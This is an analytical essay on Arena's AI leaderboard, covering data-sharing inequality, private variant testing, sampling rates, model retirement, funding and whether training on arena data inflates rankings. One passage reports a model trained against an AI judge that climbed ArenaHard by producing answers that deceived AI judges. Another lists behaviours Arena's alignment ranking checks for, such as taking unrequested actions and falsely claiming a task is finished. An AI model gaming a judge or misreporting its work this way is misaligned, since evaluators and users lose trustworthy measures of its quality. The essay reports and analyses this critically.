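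The best reply is that relevance matters as well as quantity. Arena's votes come from the same community that will judge the next model, and a laboratory cannot easily buy an equivalent. The fine-tuning experiments also give some evidence of diminishing returns, since the newer models, which had probably seen plenty of similar material, gained little from more. A small provider would probably gain more from its first million votes than a large one would from another million, in which case release would narrow the gap between them but not close it.

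Computing power would also remain unequal, and might matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that after equal training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in their models' scores, up from 70% before it, and that this factor rose with the computing used in initial training. If an arena behaved the same way, full release would make its ranking follow computing budgets more closely. This might disappoint small laboratories, but it is a weak reason to withhold the data. More computing usually makes a better model, and a leaderboard is supposed to rank better models higher. Arena also controls who gets its data, but not who can afford computing power.

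Releasing all the data could also make the leading models harder to rank. If providers with similar computing budgets all trained on the same votes, their models' scores would probably move closer together, and the order at the top could depend on even fewer votes than Huang and colleagues found. Arena might then do better to report a group of leading models instead of a single winner.

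## The case for equal testing and disclosure rules

Singh and colleagues ask for much less data than Dominguez-Olmedo does. They want Arena to publish only the records outsiders would need to check that it treats every provider equally, not every conversation. These records would show which models Arena tested, which it retired, and how often it matched each pair of models. Singh and colleagues suggest that Arena publish them every quarter, covering the previous quarter.

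Singh and colleagues are also concerned about the voters, who write prompts and judge answers for free while large companies get most of the benefit. Dominguez-Olmedo would solve this by giving everyone the data afterwards, whereas Singh and colleagues would change how Arena distributes it in the first place.

### The audit and its authors

The audit covers 243 models from 42 providers. Singh and colleagues drew on five sources, some of which other researchers cannot obtain.

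| Source | Size | Who has it |
|---|---:|---|
| Battles Arena had published, April 2023 to August 2024 | about 2 million | Anyone |
| Leaderboard entries, January 2024 to April 2025 | 14,300 | Anyone |
| Battles involving Cohere's models, supplied by Arena | 43,729 | Cohere and Arena |
| Prompts sent to Cohere's models | 567,319 | Cohere and Arena |
| Battles gathered by a script, January to March 2025 | 5,864 | The researchers |

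About 90% of the published battles include only the votes, without the conversation text. LMSYS had attached these votes to tutorial notebooks, and Arena leaves them out of its count of 200,000 published votes. If they are included, the public had the votes from about two-thirds of all battles by April 2025, but the text from less than a tenth. Including them also raises the public share of the votes Arena had collected by 2026, to as much as 2.8% of the 82 million total and 24% of the votes behind the text leaderboard.

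Singh and colleagues used a script to run about 150 battles a day on Arena's site. They asked both models who they were, which makes Arena discard the vote. They then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. This was the only way they could see private variants, because Arena removes those variants' battles from the data it releases.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere competes on the leaderboard. The Canadian news outlet The Logic reported that the company's newest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time. Another author worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models in the arena.

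Singh and colleagues disclose Cohere's interest and say that it led to the study. In late 2024 they noticed that Aya Expanse, an open-weight Cohere model, seemed to appear less often than proprietary models. They asked Arena about this in November and learned that some providers were testing several variants privately. In December Arena published a policy that, by their account, promised consistent sampling. They began the audit when the differences seemed to continue.

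Cohere would gain from most of the changes the paper recommends, which is a good reason to check the paper's figures. Anyone can recount the data shares and the retirements from the leaderboard's public history. The sampling rates are harder to check because nobody else can now collect battles from early 2025. But a researcher with no stake in the arena would not have received Cohere's prompts or its 43,729 battles.

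The paper appeared in April 2025, and later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, Singh and colleagues no longer name companies, calling Meta "one provider" and Google and OpenAI "the top two providers". They also now say that their largest gain from training on arena data, 112%, was on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts. The preprint's abstract had placed the gain "on the arena distribution", and Arena had objected that ArenaHard does not represent the live arena. The estimated data shares did not change. In their conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues still name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta as the providers with much higher sampling rates.

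### Who received the data

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories, including the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

They also grouped the models by licence. The groups' shares are less uneven when divided by the number of models in each group.

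| Group | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.8% | 0.21% |

The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model, and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one. The gap is as much between large and small organisations as between closed and open models, since Meta, which makes the open-weight Llama models, was one of the four largest recipients.

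In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models. It put their share of the total at 40.9%, saying the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper does count those models, but in a separate group. Adding the two open groups gives 38.5%, only 2.4 points below LMArena's figure.

The two counts may cover different periods, and how the audit sorted licences could also explain part of the difference. Singh and colleagues treated models with no recorded licence as proprietary. They counted any model with an Apache or MIT licence as fully open source, even if its maker had not published the training data. Both sides agree that proprietary models received about three-fifths of the data, but they disagree about whether that is unfair.

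Each battle sends one prompt to two models, so three million votes represent six million answers. OpenAI's 20.4% is a share of those answers, not of battles. If its models had never been paired with each other, they would have received prompts from about 41% of all battles.

The estimates leave out private variants, so they are probably too low for the providers that tested the most. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. The estimates may be too high for the makers of open models that another company hosts.

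### How often each model appeared

Arena decides how often users see each model. For every provider, Singh and colleagues looked for the highest sampling rate that any of its models reached on a single day, using only days on which the script had collected at least 100 battles. These are some of the peaks:

| Provider | Model | Battles that day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Google | enigma (private variant) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
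| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private variant) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private variant) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private variant) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
| Allen Institute | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private variant) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

Each battle has two models, so the rates for all models add up to 200%. If 60 models shared the battles equally, each would appear in 3.3% of them. The models at the bottom of this table were therefore not necessarily getting less than an equal share, but the ones at the top were getting about ten times as much.

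The samples are small, but chance does not explain a gap this wide. The 95% interval is about 27% to 42% for Google's peak and about 1% to 8% for Reka's. Both models were private variants, so the difference between public and private models does not explain the gap either.

Peak rates exaggerate the usual difference between providers, though. Google had about 25 models in the data and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of a high result. New models also got extra battles, and OpenAI's peak came the day after it released GPT-4.5. Among Google's public models, the highest rate in the sample was 10.6%, for the open-weight Gemma 3. DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model, reached 13.2%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a proprietary model almost a year old, peaked at 1.7%. Comparing average rates for models of the same age and strength would have been a better test of whether Arena favoured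 particular companies.

Arena confirmed in its reply that it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience. The largest laboratories often have several of the best models, so they received more battles. This is a reasonable way to run a popular website, but it also means that the providers already at the top collect the most new data, which they can use to build their next models.

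Arena gave new models extra weight when choosing models for battles. Every private variant was new, so a provider that tested many of them left fewer battles for public models. Arena's rules now limit this effect only loosely. A fifth of battles must be between two public models and the rest need only one, so private variants can fill up to 40% of all places in battles.

In its current policy, Arena says that its scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling rates, because it reweights the battles. Suppose a model has had 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another. Giving each of the 100 battles nine times the weight makes the two pairings count equally. But a model that appears ten times as often as another will still have a margin of error about a third as wide, and its provider will still receive ten times as many prompts. Reweighting also cannot make up for the many battles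 that never take place because models have been retired.

### What retirement can do to a ranking

A retired model collects no new votes, and its provider gets no new prompts from it. In 2025 Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April that year, and called these models "silently deprecated".

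The two figures probably overlap. The paper's removal rates for each licence group cover both listed and unlisted models, and they correspond to about 205 models in total. Even if all 47 listed models were among them, about 158 others had almost disappeared from battles without a public notice.

Arena removed 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models, leaving about 20% of proprietary models and about 12% of open ones active. Singh and colleagues did not adjust these figures for model age or score. Arena retires older and weaker models first, so a group with more of them would lose a larger share even under a neutral rule.

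Retiring a model can also change the scores of the models that stay. Singh and colleagues showed this by simulating four models, A to D, on two kinds of prompt. On Task 1, D is the weakest model and beats B 10% of the time. On Task 2, it beats B 80% of the time and C 90%, but usually loses to A. The first 1,000 battles are mostly Task 1, and Task 2 gradually takes over in the next 1,000. In one version all four models stay to the end, and in the other D retires halfway through.

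When D retired, A and D ranked lower than they should have, and B and C ranked higher. A simplified calculation from the paper's win probabilities shows why. Each number below is a model's expected number of wins if it battled each of the other three once, with a tie counting as half a win. The prompts are an even mix of the two tasks, except that after retirement D's results come only from Task 1.

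| Model | D stays | D retires |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1.725 (1st) | 1.625 (2nd) |
| B | 1.675 (2nd) | 2.025 (1st) |
| C | 1.250 (4th) | 1.550 (3rd) |
| D | 1.350 (3rd) | 0.800 (4th) |

B gains the most because its easy wins over D on Task 1 still count, and it is never compared with D on Task 2, where it would usually lose. Reweighting could not correct this because there are no votes involving D on the new prompts.

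The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder a ranking, but not that this has happened at Arena. Singh and colleagues chose the win probabilities, and B's chance of beating D falls from 90% on one task to 20% on the other. Few pairs of real chatbots are likely to show such a large swing between kinds of prompt, since Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores.

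Arena's prompts have changed. Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while Chinese rose to 16.4% in March 2024 and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A model that was good at Russian and left in 2023 may well have too low a score today. Bringing retired models back and collecting new votes would test this. LMSYS did so with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which still did well, but one model is weak evidence. Arena could repeat the test with a sample of open-weight models, which it can run without their makers keeping a service online.

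In another simulation, with 2,000 battles among seven models, Singh and colleagues restricted which models could meet until the network of comparisons was too sparse to rank them reliably. The resulting ranking put the four weakest models in the wrong order. With the same number of battles but a denser network, the ranking was correct for all seven. Sparse comparisons, too, could distort a leaderboard in principle, but Singh and colleagues had about 2 million actual battles and do not report finding a break in the network.

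### The five recommendations and what became of them

Singh and colleagues sent their recommendations to Arena before publishing the paper. By October 2026, Arena's policy met one of them in full.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every model tested, including private variants, and allow no withdrawals | Only the provider gets a private variant's score, and it may withdraw the model during the test | Not adopted |
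| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each provider | Providers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows | Not adopted |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models, such as the lowest-scoring 30% of each | Arena may retire any model, with no balance between licences | Not adopted |
| Sample fairly, by choosing the pairs whose scores are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments | Partly adopted |
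| Publish a full list of retired models | Arena records all models retired from battles in a public list | Adopted |

Arena's changelog now links to a list of retired models on GitHub, but the reasons for retiring a model have become vaguer. Under the rule that Singh and colleagues criticised, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model at the same or a lower price. They complained that Arena had not defined a series, and that prices meant little for models it hosted free. In its 2026 policy, Arena gives only examples of reasons, such as one newer model in the series, and sets no minimum number of votes. Outsiders can see which models have been retired but have less information for judging whether the decisions were justified.

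On sampling, Arena has moved towards equal treatment, though not by the method that Singh and colleagues wanted. They asked for a rule from the platform's own founding paper, which chooses pairs of models by how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty:

> chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has had and v is the variance in its results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be chosen next as one with 400. This would help a neglected model such as Aya Expanse, but it would not make the data shares equal, because a provider that kept launching models would keep adding pairs with few battles.

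Under Arena's "typically uniform" sampling, a provider with ten models still gets about ten times the battles of a provider with one. Arena also allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", which could permit the old practice of favouring the best models. The policy doesn't commit Arena to publishing the sampling rates, so outsiders would need another script to measure them.

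The proposal on retirement is the hardest to defend. If proprietary models score higher on average, retiring the bottom 30% of each group would sometimes remove a proprietary model and keep a weaker open one. Singh and colleagues think this is worthwhile because it keeps open models visible and the network of comparisons connected. Users who come to Arena to try the best models might disagree. If Arena retired all models under the same rule, based on age and score, and explained each retirement, it would address most of the fairness complaint without a quota.

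Arena's main answer to the charge of favouritism was that its testing rules were already equal. It said that larger laboratories submitted more variants because they developed more models, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, and has since done so. That promise supports part of the complaint, because Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some providers knew they could run several at once. The 2026 wording fixes this, but equal permission still favours companies that can afford to build many variants, so a cap on the number tested would change more than clearer wording.

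Publishing the variants' scores would not reduce users' privacy. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, proposed a modest form of disclosure, a footnote on the top-ranked model giving the number of variants its provider had tested and the score of each. Readers could then see whether all the variants did well or just one came out ahead. Arena had replied to the audit that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison pointed out that this does not answer the complaint, because the provider can see all the scores before choosing which model to release. The footnote would contain no prompts, answers or individual votes, so it could expose only the providers' confidential information.

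## The case for limited release

Arena says it publishes scores only for models people can use, so that users can check the results by trying the models themselves. This is part of a broader defence that the company, then called LMArena, set out for new users in June 2025. It described the site as a place to develop models as well as rank them, where providers learn from users before a release and share in the data afterwards.

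### New prompts and useful feedback

LMArena estimated that around 70% of prompts each month are new, and concluded that no model could prepare for the questions it would face, however many variants its provider tested. The post does not explain how different a prompt has to be to count as new. If the figure is roughly right, memorising old prompts would help a provider little, though training on the test task might still help.

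The same figure weakens the case for secrecy, because if most prompts are new each month, publishing last year's should do little harm to this year's ranking. In 2024 LMSYS said it was holding data back to prevent leakage, but limited release does little to prevent leakage when Arena shares conversations with the companies best able to train on them.

Arena doesn't regard such training as a problem. LMArena told users that their preferences had already changed how companies trained models and which ones they released. A provider might learn what phrasing people find helpful, which code they prefer or what tone seems more human. LMArena made a similar argument about private variants in its reply to Singh and colleagues. It wrote that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, so users and providers both gain when a company uses Arena to pick its best variant.

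How much users gain depends on whether they vote for what serves them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters favoured responses that agreed with bad moral claims, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. The argument also supports sharing data more widely than Arena does, because if feedback makes models better, giving it to more developers should improve more models.

Confidential test scores are easier to defend. If companies expected their weak variants to appear on a public leaderboard, they would probably test fewer variants there, and users would see fewer unreleased models. Arena points out in its FAQ that AI companies already compare many versions privately, and says that it opens this process to everyone. The claim of openness is only partly true, since the public can vote on the variants but cannot see their scores.

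LMArena's best example of equal access was Cohere, where most of its critics worked. Between January 2025 and its reply to the audit, LMArena helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI and OpenAI. This shows that a provider outside the top few could get tests. But LMArena gave no figures for Meta or Google, and Cohere had learned only in November 2024 that other companies were testing several variants at once.

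Arena also says that the conversations it publishes, with identifying details removed, let researchers verify models' performance independently. These conversations are a sample, which is enough for much research but not for an audit of the current leaderboard.

### Who pays for the models

Every battle needs answers from two models, and the user pays for neither. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes Janie Gu, a product manager at the data-labelling company Scale AI, on its rival leaderboard, which also relies on unpaid voters. Gu said they saw free access as a perk, because the models typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

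Someone has to cover that cost, and data that anyone can download is harder to sell. If Arena published everything at once, a competitor could analyse the votes without paying for the battles, and laboratories could train on them without becoming customers. Arena does not give this as its reason for withholding data, but its investors have been more open about the data's commercial value. When Arena raised its first $100 million in May 2025, Bucky Moore of the venture firm Lightspeed said in LMArena's announcement that the company was building "one of the most valuable data assets in AI". In the same announcement, the company told users that great science requires open data.

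In the post announcing the company in spring 2025, LMArena said it had not fully worked out its business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. It launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September that year.

The business then grew quickly. In January, LMArena (2026) announced a second funding round, led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. In June, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported the revenue milestone in *$100M in eight months*. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

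| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | paid service not yet launched |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

Annualised revenue scales a recent period up to a year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that customers pay for what they use and that the chief executive acknowledges the revenue is not recurring. Arena would therefore lose income if a laboratory stopped ordering evaluations.

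Arena's own figures allow a rough estimate of revenue per vote. In January 2026 it said users had cast 50 million votes since the previous May, on top of about 3 million before that. By the end of June the total had passed 82 million, so about 29 million votes had arrived in just under six months, a rate of around 60 million a year.

> $100 million / 60 million votes ≈ $1.67 per vote

Customers also pay for analysis and fast delivery, so the votes alone are presumably worth less.

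Publishing old votes would threaten only part of this income. A laboratory with an unreleased model needs people to vote on that model, and an archive would not contain those votes. Old votes could replace Arena's service mainly for customers who want training data or a general picture of what users like, and LMArena's January post listed "fresh" data among the things customers wanted. Arena could probably publish its votes a year late and keep most of its business. The cost argument is much stronger against releasing every new conversation immediately.

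### Yupp and the price of preferences

Yupp is a useful test of how much preference data is worth, because it sold the same kind of data and failed. According to Nico's *Paid to use AI*, an issue of the start-up newsletter Failory, Yupp raised $33 million, opened to the public in June 2025 and signed up more than 1.3 million people, who could compare answers from over 800 models. Users spent credits to ask questions and earned them by rating the answers, and some could later exchange credits for money. Several AI laboratories bought the resulting data, and Yupp also ran its own leaderboard. It announced its closure on 31 March 2026.

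According to Nico, the founders explained that AI use had moved from chatbots to agents, which use tools, keep a memory and carry out tasks. Choosing between two answers matters less to someone who wants a job done. Nico adds that laboratories were spending their money on experts instead of the general public, and cites a TechCrunch report that they increasingly used specialists and people with doctorates. Nico also suspects that users got tired of comparing answers.

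Those reasons apply to Arena too, yet its annualised revenue more than tripled between December and June, so they do not seem enough to make a business fail. Design Arena also offers free blind comparisons and sells the results to laboratories. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *Design Arena B2B Data Model* that Design Arena has $60 million in annualised revenue and about ten staff. The revenue figure may be off by a lot, but there is evidently a market for these results.

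Arena's advantage over Yupp may have been its fame. A laboratory that tests a model on Arena learns how it is likely to rank on a leaderboard that journalists already follow, which Yupp could not offer. If customers pay mainly for this and for a large live audience, Arena can publish more of its old data without losing much business. Yupp's failure alone can't prove that they do, though, because Yupp was also younger and had to reward its voters.

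Arena deliberately does not pay its voters. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with the company, reports that Arena fears payment would attract people who vote for the money and so corrupt the ranking. Arena was looking into rewards that would avoid this, but had not introduced any by January.

Yupp's founders seem to have been right about agents. Arena launched its Agent Mode around May 2026, and Angelopoulos reported at the end of June that it was handling more than 5 million turns a month and growing by 10% a week. At that rate, use doubles about every seven weeks. As customers' interest moves to agents, Arena's old chatbot votes become harder to sell, so Arena gives up less revenue by releasing them.

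### A referee paid by the players

Arena now gets its income from companies whose models it ranks. In March 2026, TechCrunch's *Equity podcast* (2026) asked two of Arena's founders how they could build a neutral benchmark "when the companies they're ranking are also their backers".

"Backers" is a little misleading if it means shareholders. The investors Arena has named are mostly venture funds, along with the University of California and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell, and none is a leading AI laboratory. The two firms that led the October round do provide an indirect link, since Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. Arena's customers put more immediate pressure on it than its investors do.

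Selling higher scores outright would be bad business. Arena's customers compete with one another, and each would object if a rival could buy a better rank. When the founders announced the company, they wrote that neutrality and trust would always be essential to its success. Television ratings work in a similar way, which is presumably why Sacra titled its report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Nielsen measures audiences and sells the figures to the networks, which need numbers that their advertisers and rivals will accept.

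This incentive protects paying customers from each other, but it offers less protection to a university group that has one open-weight model and buys nothing. If Arena gave all its customers somewhat more exposure at that group's expense, no customer would have a reason to complain. Singh and colleagues object largely to that kind of disadvantage.

Arena's conflict of interest is most direct in private testing. Its customers pay by use, so if it bills for private tests, the cap on variants that Singh and colleagues want would reduce its income. Arena was already defending unlimited testing in spring 2025, before it had a paid service, which suggests that it may believe in the rule. But it had announced by then that it was becoming a company, and it now also has a financial reason to keep the rule.

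Neutrality matters more now that Arena also ranks models on alignment, meaning whether they behave as people intend. Arena introduced this ranking with its October funding round. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the test checks whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary table, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Arena said in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. A company could reasonably cite a good result to a worried customer or regulator, who would want to know whether that company was also paying Arena.

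### What outsiders can check

Arena responds to the conflict by saying that customers buy analysis and everyone gets the same ranking. When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to keep the leaderboard free and to judge all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to devote a "sizable portion" of its sampling to public and open-source models.

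The promise of equal treatment is hard to check, because the votes in the 140k set end almost two months before the paid service began. LMArena reported in January that it had released 145,000 battles since the previous May, and the 140k set accounts for nearly all of them. The public therefore has almost no votes from the period since Arena began to have paying customers, and cannot use the data to test whether payment makes a difference.

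A proper test would require a list of Arena's customers, which neither the launch post nor the June revenue announcement provides. With that list, the date each customer started paying and the daily sampling rates, an outsider could see whether a provider's models began to appear more often after it signed a contract. With the votes and filtering rules, they could also see whether Arena had treated the provider's results differently. None of this would require publishing any user's prompts, although some customers might object to being named.

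Angelopoulos compares Arena to a democracy, where participation matters because voting is how people are represented. The comparison supports more disclosure than Arena now offers. Election officials keep individual ballots secret but publish the counts in enough detail for the losing side to check them. Arena could do much the same by publishing its vote data without text or voter identifiers, as it promised to do in 2025.

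### The voters' side of the bargain

Arena, a company valued at $3.1 billion, now sells what it learns from the questions and judgments that voters supply. Felicis, one of its investors, writes that millions of human judgments fuel Arena's insights and, "increasingly, its revenue".

In return, users get free access to the newest models, sometimes before their release. LMArena also argues that unpaid votes are better because people cast them out of real interest, and that its volunteers include experts whom a labelling firm could not hire. Many users probably consider this a fair exchange. Revenue is less than two dollars per vote, so most of them would not have much to claim.

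People who voted in the early years have a stronger complaint. According to Sacra, they had given about 3 million votes to a university research project by April 2025, when Arena became a company. Arena never met its 2024 target for publishing the full records, and about a million of those votes are still not public in any form. These votes compare models that few people still use, so Arena would lose very little by releasing them without the text.

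## Does access to arena data raise a model's rank?

Unequal access to arena data distorts the ranking only if the data helps a model rank higher. It probably does, but nobody has published a clean measurement of the effect on live votes. The disputed figure, a 112% gain, comes from an experiment judged entirely by an AI model.

### The fine-tuning experiment

Singh and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command models and trained three copies of it to follow instructions. They trained each copy on 166,400 examples (1,300 steps of 128). Arena battles supplied none of the examples for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

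They then ran the copies on ArenaHard. For each of its 500 prompts, a version of GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate against Llama | Relative gain | MMLU |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
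| 70% | 49.9% | 112.3% | 65.9% |

The 112% is a relative gain in win rate:

> (49.9 − 23.5) / 23.5 ≈ 1.123

The third copy won about 26 more comparisons per hundred than the first, enough to draw level with Llama, which had beaten the first copy badly. Relative gains look large when the starting point is low. If the first copy had won 40% of its comparisons, the same increase would have been a relative gain of 66%.

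An AI judge measured this gain, whereas Arena scores come from human votes. If human voters had split the same way as the judge, the Arena formula would put the first copy about 205 points below Llama and the third copy within a point of it. That gain of about 204 points is six times the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on the leaderboard in November 2026. The effect on Arena score therefore depends heavily on whether people would have agreed with the judge.

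Most of the improvement came from the first portion of arena data. Raising the share of arena data from 0% to 30% added 19.2 percentage points to the win rate, and raising it from 30% to 70% added 7.2. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so the second gain is also less certain. This fits the idea that a small provider gains more from its first arena data than a large one does from additional data.

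Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they had only limited arena data, while some providers have far more. They also trained only three copies and did not tune the mix. A large provider might therefore gain more, but the design could also overstate the effect of arena data. The total amount of training was fixed, so arena data replaced other material, including multilingual tasks, and losing those does not lower scores on a test made up of English prompts. The copies may also have learned from better answers, since Arena battles include answers from the leading models. In that case, some of the gain came from imitating good answers and had little to do with exposure to the kinds of questions Arena's users ask.

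### Overfitting or a specialised gain?

Singh and colleagues treat the MMLU results as a warning of overfitting, where a model does well on inputs like its training data and worse on unfamiliar ones. The evidence for this is thin. The copy with 30% arena data scored 2.1 points lower on MMLU than the copy with none, but the copy with 70% scored only 0.6 points lower. If arena data caused the drop, the copy with 70% should have scored lowest.

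The gain looks specialised. The copies got much better at answering open-ended requests but stayed about as good at multiple-choice questions. This is roughly to be expected, because practice at writing answers that people like does not teach a model much law or chemistry.

MMLU is also too different from an arena to settle whether the copies overfitted. A more informative test would have used open-ended requests from people who had never visited Arena. If the copies had improved there too, it would have meant that they had learned a general skill from the arena data and deserved a higher rank. Otherwise, the charge of overfitting would have been much stronger.

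### What ArenaHard can stand in for

In its reply to the audit, LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human labels, and concluded that the experiment provides no evidence about the live arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its creators reported a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's ranking.

That correlation describes a group of different models. Some are far more capable than others, and the capable ones tend to please both human voters and AI judges. Suppose that a model's score on each test is its general quality plus something peculiar to that test, and that the peculiar parts are unrelated and equally variable. Then

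> correlation = Q / (Q + E)

Q is the variance in quality between models, and E is the variance of the peculiar part. A correlation of 0.986 means E is about 1.4% of Q. The square root of 1.4% is about 12%, so the typical peculiarity is about 12% as large as the typical difference in quality.

This doesn't show how large the peculiar part can become once somebody trains for it. A model trained on ArenaHard-like prompts might move up a long way on ArenaHard while its general quality hardly changes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. A model with only 8 billion parameters, trained against an AI judge, outranked far stronger models on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts by producing answers that deceived AI judges. An effect that drastic is unlikely in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because the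 copies learned from examples and were not trained against a judge.

Other evidence supports ArenaHard. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model in their own way, then asked people to compare the resulting models blind. The rank correlation between the newer version of ArenaHard and the human ratings was 0.85. That is weaker than 98.6%, but these models differed only in their later training, as Singh and colleagues' copies did. An ArenaHard gain of 26 points would therefore probably have brought some gain with human voters, though the size of that gain is unknown.

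Random inconsistency in the judge is a smaller worry. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers repeatedly. Between two identical runs, the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out and the total moved by about one point. The most influential change of instructions moved it by only about four points. It is still uncertain whether the judge's choices match the public's preferences.

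### How often the same prompts come back

A provider might use arena data to prepare for particular prompts, or to learn what people ask about or what kind of answer they like. Preparing for particular prompts helps only if users submit those prompts again.

Singh and colleagues measured how often prompts repeat in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates removed 20.14% of the prompts on average, and 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when prompts almost identical in meaning are included.

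Arena describes its prompts as mostly new. Its April 2025 *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that, on a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no close match on any earlier day. In 2026, Arena said about 80% of each day's queries were new.

The two sides' figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 20% includes repeats within a single month, many of which occur when someone sends the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row. Arena found that removing same-day repeats raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. A provider can hardly benefit from these repeats, because the user finishes long before the provider could retrain its model.

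The two studies also defined a match differently. Both turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Arena counted scores of 0.7 or higher as duplicates, while Singh and colleagues required more than 0.95. They used different software to produce the numbers, so the thresholds are not strictly comparable, but Arena's was evidently looser. The 25% of prompts that Arena classed as familiar include many that ask for the same thing in other words.

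Repeated prompts are often trivial. Greetings made up 2.1% of Arena's sample. Other repeated prompts were favourite tests, such as asking how many r's are in "strawberry", and these became more common when a new model came out. A provider can gain more by training its model to get the strawberry question right than by perfecting its reply to "hi".

As a rough estimate, suppose that 7.3% of a month's battles use a prompt the provider already has, and that training on it raises the model's win rate in those battles from 50% to 60%. Its overall win rate would rise to 50.7%, adding about 5 points to its Arena score. Winning all of those battles would add about 25 points, and even that is an overestimate because Arena limits how many votes it counts for heavily repeated prompts. Memorising prompts could change the order of two neighbouring models at the top of the table, but it cannot explain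 a result as large as the one on ArenaHard.

### Knowing what people ask about

New prompts can still be of predictable kinds. Arena's visitors include many developers, and visitors' interests are skewed toward certain subjects. Singh and colleagues note that the 33,000 conversations released in 2023 include dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. A provider can use this knowledge without training on any arena prompts, by giving more weight to the subjects and languages that come up most.

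The mix of prompts changes over time, and not only in language, so recent data is more useful than old data. According to LMArena, the shares of hard prompts and coding had grown by July 2025, with hard prompts making up about a third of the total, while the shares of mathematics and creative writing had shrunk. The measured share of prompts that test instruction following also fell sharply, but mainly because LMArena had switched to a stricter model for labelling them.

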